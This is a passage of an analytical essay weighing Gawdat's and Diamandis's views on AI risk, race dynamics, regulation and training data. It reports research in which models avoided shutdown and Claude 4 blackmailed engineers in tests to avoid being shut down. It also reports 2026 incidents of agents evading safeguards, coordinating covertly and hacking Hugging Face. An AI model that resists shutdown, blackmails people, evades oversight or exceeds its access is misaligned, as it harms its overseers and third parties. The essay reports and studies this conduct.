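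This fits badly with the argument from waste. If intelligence makes AI kind, a bad upbringing matters only until the AI is intelligent enough to outgrow it. But if upbringing has a lasting effect, intelligence isn't enough to make AI kind, and the upbringing becomes a serious problem, since Gawdat thinks AI's parents have taught it mostly to kill, gamble, spy and sell. When he discusses the handover, he seems to assume that intelligence is enough. He said that even if the upbringing fails, the dystopia wouldn't last forever, because AI would eventually tell people, "Okay, kids, enough stupidity."

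The evidence for the second argument is much better. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI they learned from. They then gave the models thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown. The right-hand column covers questions for which the researchers had written no special training documents.

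| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added documents on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a far larger effect than the bad ones, and their effect carried over to the other questions and lasted through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Average performance on tests of ability fell by at most four percentage points. Models of nearly equal ability therefore made very different choices, which is consistent with Bostrom's thesis. However, these were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and choosing the right answer is easier than behaving well.

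Anthropic found a similar effect in its own, larger models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They concluded that its safety training was almost entirely ordinary chat, so when the model had to act by itself with software tools, it fell back on what it had learned earlier about how AIs behave, probably in part from science fiction. Training on documents about Claude's written principles and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

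Diamandis told Keating about this research and blamed "all these dystopian movies", but he didn't mention the gap in the safety training. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes Anthropic's phrase as "internet text that portrays AI as evil", which covers much more than films.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that training a model on examples of an AI resisting temptation reduced its misconduct in a set of tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Gawdat mostly talks about showing AI good behaviour, and this result suggests that also explaining it works better.

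A model trained on a narrow set of bad examples can also become harmful in general, which is called emergent misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports a sharp rise in harmfulness in models of every size tested. Corrective training then partly or fully reversed the rise. The results also suggest that larger models may be more susceptible, as earlier research had found.

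None of these experiments tested whether everyday human kindness improves AI. The researchers chose or wrote the training material, and much of it was about AI itself. If AI has parents, they are mainly the companies that train it, and ordinary people have much less influence than *Scary Smart* claims.

Kotler doesn't trust those parents. He recalled in EP 177 that he and Diamandis had heard the chief scientist of a large AI company, a man in his early thirties, answer a question about danger by telling the audience, "You have to trust us." Kotler thought the man was brilliant but doubted his ability to steer.

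He was just as unimpressed when Diamandis closed the discussion by hoping that a benevolent superintelligence would stabilise the world. He said that wanting to invent "a code god to save you from yourselves" was maybe the craziest thing he had heard since the scientist's remark, and that he would rather rely on people learning to cooperate. One of the others replied cheerfully that they were going to find out.

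Kotler objected to depending on such an AI's kindness, though he offered no argument that it would be unkind. His objection is strongest against handing over control completely, because by Bostrom's reasoning an AI with the wrong goals would have a reason to resist correction. The retraining that made harmful models safer was done on models that people still controlled.

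## What each man wants done in the meantime

Gawdat thinks people should act on the dangers of AI without waiting to learn how likely they are. In Moonshots EP 177, he reasoned that if there is a 10% chance of AI destroying everything, most rational people will ask what it would take to prevent it, and if the chance is 50%, they will do whatever it takes. He also asked who would be afraid to play Russian roulette with one bullet in the gun, or with two.

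Suppose a catastrophe would destroy 100 units of whatever people value, and a precaution would halve the chance of it. If the risk is 10%, the precaution lowers it to 5% and is worth up to 5 units. If the risk is 50%, it falls to 25% and the precaution is worth up to 25 units. So the higher risk justifies giving up five times as much, but not an unlimited amount. If nobody can put a number on the end of humanity, as Gawdat could reply, then a 10% risk would also justify almost any sacrifice, and it would hardly matter which of his two figures was right.

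The comparison to Russian roulette helps his case more. One bullet in six chambers is a risk of about 17%, and hardly anyone would accept it. But the player gains nothing by surviving, whereas the people building AI expect cures and cheap energy, which slowing down would delay. Diamandis might add that a pause could raise other risks, since he asks whether humanity can survive without superintelligence. A pause that cut the risk from AI by five percentage points but raised other risks by the same amount would make nobody safer.

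Gawdat would deal first with the harm people do using AI, partly because a precaution has to work and he sees no technical answer to the long-term danger.

### Why nobody stops racing

Gawdat thinks the AI race continues because everyone in it is afraid of losing. In Digital Disruption's *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity*, he described it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off cooperating. The United States doesn't want to lose to China, Google doesn't want to lose to OpenAI, and their rivals feel the same way.

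Gawdat told Diamandis that the competitors will stop racing only if they come to hold one of two beliefs. One is mutually assured destruction (MAD), the belief that the race will harm everyone. The other is mutually assured prosperity (MAP), the belief that everyone will do well and nobody will "stab them in the back". He calls this the MAD-MAP spectrum, though he also says there is nothing in between.

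The table shows how each belief would change the game for country A. The scores are invented, and higher is better. Country B faces the same choices.

| Country A | Country B | A's score in an ordinary race | A's score if it believes in MAD | A's score if it believes in MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Races | Cooperates | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Cooperates | Races | 1 | 0 | 1 |
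| Races | Races | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the ordinary race, A should always race. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B reasons the same way, so they each get 2, though they would each get 3 if both cooperated.

Under MAP, A prefers to cooperate if B does, but still prefers to race if B races. With these scores, cooperating has the higher expected score only if A thinks B is more than 50% likely to cooperate.

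Under MAD, A gains nothing by racing or by stopping alone. But Gawdat allowed that some might still "win a little more than others" in a ruinous contest, and in that case A would race once it thought B was racing. Whether or not A thinks it could win more than B, it needs a way to find out what B is doing.

Gawdat said on Digital Disruption that he had asked Trixie, his AI co-author, why Robert Oppenheimer built a nuclear bomb. Trixie answered that it was out of fear that Germany was building one, then told him the Germans had started and stopped within about three and a half months. Gawdat concluded that fear had taken away reason. But this seems to describe only the first German project, which began in April 1939. The German army started another that September and didn't give up hope of a wartime bomb until 1942. The Allies didn't have good evidence of how little Germany had achieved until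 late 1944. Their fear was reasonable given what they knew, and inspectors would have helped more than calmer scientists.

Somebody in EP 177, probably Kotler, said that game theory had already solved the problem with "tit for tat", the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. This works when the players can see each other's moves and expect to keep playing. But a company can hide what it is training, and a large enough lead in AI could end the game before a rival responds.

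Gawdat's model for cooperation is CERN, the European physics laboratory, where many countries share one particle accelerator and its results. He says they share because no nation could manage alone and everyone benefits from a better understanding of physics. The first reason fits AI less well than the second, because several companies can already afford to build their own systems, and Diamandis put investment in AI at a billion dollars a day. CERN's founding convention also rules out military work, which is much harder to separate from AI than from particle physics. Gawdat wants the results to be open to everyone, as at CERN, but that would include the rogue actors Diamandis fears.

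MAP has another difficulty. Gawdat described a man with $20 billion who wonders what is wrong with him because somebody else has $21 billion. If leaders think like that, making everyone richer won't persuade them to cooperate, because they want to be ahead.

The heads of AI companies now describe the race much as Gawdat does. At Davos in January 2026, they said they would prefer to slow down but wouldn't do so alone, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan as signatories; Kaplan had spoken at Diamandis's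 Summit the year before. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told reporters he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

This supports Gawdat's diagnosis, but it also shows that his remedy leaves out a way to make restraint work, which is what the signatories are asking for. They already believe that restraint would be good for everyone, and they are still racing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement does not call for a pause now.

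In September 2026, three state lawmakers asked the companies to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They shorten the name to MAP, which is also Gawdat's term for his belief about who will benefit, apparently by coincidence. The lawmakers' MAP would be an agreement among companies to keep safety work ahead of the race to build AI, but the lawmakers have no power over companies in China.

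### Whether it takes a disaster

Near the end of EP 177, Diamandis described a conversation with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who thought people would not change course until something frightened them badly, perhaps an accident that was two or three on a scale of ten. Diamandis compared humanity to a child who has to burn its fingers on the stove, however often its parents warn it. Gawdat agreed completely. He had already pointed out that experts had expected a pandemic for years, but the world stopped only when one arrived.

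Schmidt's examples were Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were very different accidents. Chernobyl killed people and has the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents. People who hope for a small, useful disaster can't choose how big it will be.

The theory had something like a test in 2026, when OpenAI's agents got round their safeguards, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The three lawmakers called this conduct "a warning shot to us all", according to a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. An August statement from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), said models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations. He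 called for mandatory rules.

The incidents alarmed politicians, as Schmidt would have predicted. But company heads had said months earlier that they wanted to slow down, and calls for rules fall far short of an international agreement. The incidents also fit badly with the two men's main fear, because no criminal or general told these models to attack anyone.

### Gawdat's programme

Gawdat wants governments to regulate how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. He told Diamandis that regulating development was like telling toolmakers to produce a hammer that can drive nails but can't hit anyone on the head. He said that governments don't understand hammers and that even the toolmaker can't make one like that. He would make it a crime to publish a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI, without declaring it, and would hold people legally liable for using AI to manipulate the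 public.

The computer scientist Ion Stoica (2026) makes a similar case in the title of his Fortune commentary, *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, and asks why anyone would regulate AI that way. The comparison works well for ordinary tools. A law against fraud covers letters, phone calls and deepfakes, and lawmakers don't have to rewrite it whenever a new model comes out.

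But an AI, unlike a hammer, can break into someone else's system without a user telling it to. In the Hugging Face case there was no misbehaving user to prosecute, so any responsibility lay with the developer. Punishing people afterwards is also a poor defence against someone who wants to start a pandemic. If even the makers can't prevent their product from causing harm, that is a reason to watch them more closely.

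By 2026, several American states had laws that apply to AI developers. Amodei names SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois as transparency laws that Anthropic supported. Such laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. This largely answers Gawdat's point about ignorance, because officials can require the people who do understand a model to explain what they tested. Amodei thinks transparency is no longer enough and wants binding rules.

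These rules have gaps. The European Union's AI Act also obliges developers to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that a narrow reading of the act could leave cases like the Hugging Face break-in unreported. President Trump's 2026 order asks companies to let the government evaluate advanced models thirty days before release, but compliance is voluntary, and Tusk Ventures' *For AI, the Worm Has Turned* calls the order "very industry-friendly".

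Gawdat would leave the building of AI unregulated, which also conflicts with his hope for a treaty. An agreement to stop the race to build AI, whether under MAD or MAP, would have to cover its development.

Gawdat's simpler rule for investors and business people is that they shouldn't fund, promote or use an AI if they wouldn't want their own son or daughter on the receiving end of it. This is a good test for a gambling app or an artificial girlfriend, but it helps less with a general model because, as Tristan Harris points out, the same ability can serve good and bad uses. A weapons manufacturer could also say that the weapon protects his children. And an investor who turns down a harmful project may just leave it for someone else to fund, which is the prisoner's dilemma again.

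Gawdat told individuals to learn the AI tools, as he has, and to tell politicians that they want cooperation with China. In the Digital Disruption interview, he said the people who do well in the next few years will be those who master AI, are good at human connection, or can tell what is true. He wants people to behave ethically in the hope that AI will copy them. He also hugs his loved ones and tries to enjoy every day.

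### Diamandis's programme

Diamandis talks less about rules. In EP 177, he wondered whether the answer was mindset, meaning ways of thinking that would help people "survive and thrive" as AI takes over work they have built their identities around. He said that most people, when asked about themselves, start with their job, so losing it threatens more than their income.

He also thinks humanity needs a positive future to aim for. He complained that 99% of Hollywood's films about the future are dystopian, and the group could think of only one counterexample, *Star Trek*. He usually tackles problems by offering prizes, and the Future Vision XPRIZE is a competition for hopeful visions of the future. Such stories could give people something to work towards, and might improve AI models that learn from them. But they will not stop governments from racing to develop AI out of fear of their rivals.

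The third part is faster science. In June 2025, Diamandis looked forward to breakthroughs in physics, chemistry and biology within one to two years, which he expected to bring the next layer of abundance. His show later promoted a paper called "Solve Everything". StationLM's *The AI CEO Arrives*, a summary of Moonshots EP 230, uses AlphaFold as the main example of "domain collapse", which apparently means that AI solves most of a field at once. Gawdat admires AlphaFold too, and told Digital Disruption that it had raised the number of known protein structures from about 200,000 to more than 200 million. Both men want more AI of this kind, though predicting a protein's structure does not by itself produce a medicine.

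None of this would slow AI down, and Diamandis seems to know it. He said in EP 177 that there is no on/off switch, that AI's progress is unstoppable and that he didn't see leaders of the free world acting. He asked what safety valves existed, and nobody named one. His programme doesn't include one either, since it is meant to prepare people for what is coming and make the good outcome more attractive.

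Kotler's suggestion would suit him better. Kotler wanted a Manhattan Project for global cooperation and asked why there was no XPRIZE for it. Gawdat ended the episode by jokingly assigning Kotler to design the prize and Diamandis to make it happen. Cooperation is probably too vague for a prize, but a reliable way to check what a rival is training would be a clear technical goal and would address the weakness in MAD-MAP.

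### Greed, fear and the pace of AI

The two programmes differ partly because the men disagree about what is wrong with people. Gawdat blames a system that has rewarded greed for generations. He compares the world to a patient with a late-stage disease who can still recover by living differently. Diamandis blames evolution. He says people evolved over 200,000 years amid danger and shortage, so their brains still run on "fear and scarcity" and make them pursue money and power.

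Neither cause is necessary for a race. The Soviet Union competed for nuclear weapons without capitalism, and a calm, generous leader would still race in the first column of the table. But both could make a race worse. Greed raises the reward for getting ahead, and fear makes each side less willing to believe that the other will cooperate. Gawdat's reforms might change the reward, and Diamandis's change of mindset might improve trust. Both would probably take longer than the two or three years the men expect to have before a serious shock.

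They also disagree about when AI went wrong. When someone asked whether the others would move to a planet where AI developed at a tenth of the speed, Gawdat apparently answered that he would go back to 2016. Diamandis said that today's AI was nearly all upside and that the next two to five years worried him. Gawdat agreed about the present but thought a small change of course around 2016 had led to the danger ahead. He said technologists had once agreed not to put AI on the open internet, teach it to write code or let agents prompt one another. Google held back its early models, and then OpenAI released its own.

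Going back to the informal agreement might not help much. Gawdat says it broke down once one company ignored it, and a second attempt would need some way to prevent that.

By 2026, people inside the leading companies were more willing to talk about slowing down than Diamandis had been. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development. The project itself disputes the claim that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful AI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes.

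Diamandis's view of pace and regulation in 2026 is less clear. The subject came up in Moonshots EP 235 (2026), after Anthropic dropped a 2023 pledge not to train advanced AI unless it could guarantee safety. According to a summary of the episode, his co-host Alex Wissner-Gross argued that safety measures by one company alone were never viable, and Dave Blundin compared the change to the erosion of Google's "don't be evil". His colleagues' opinions don't establish his. Wissner-Gross's argument is compatible with the petition that Anthropic's leaders signed four months later, because a company that can't viably slow down alone needs an agreement that includes its rivals.
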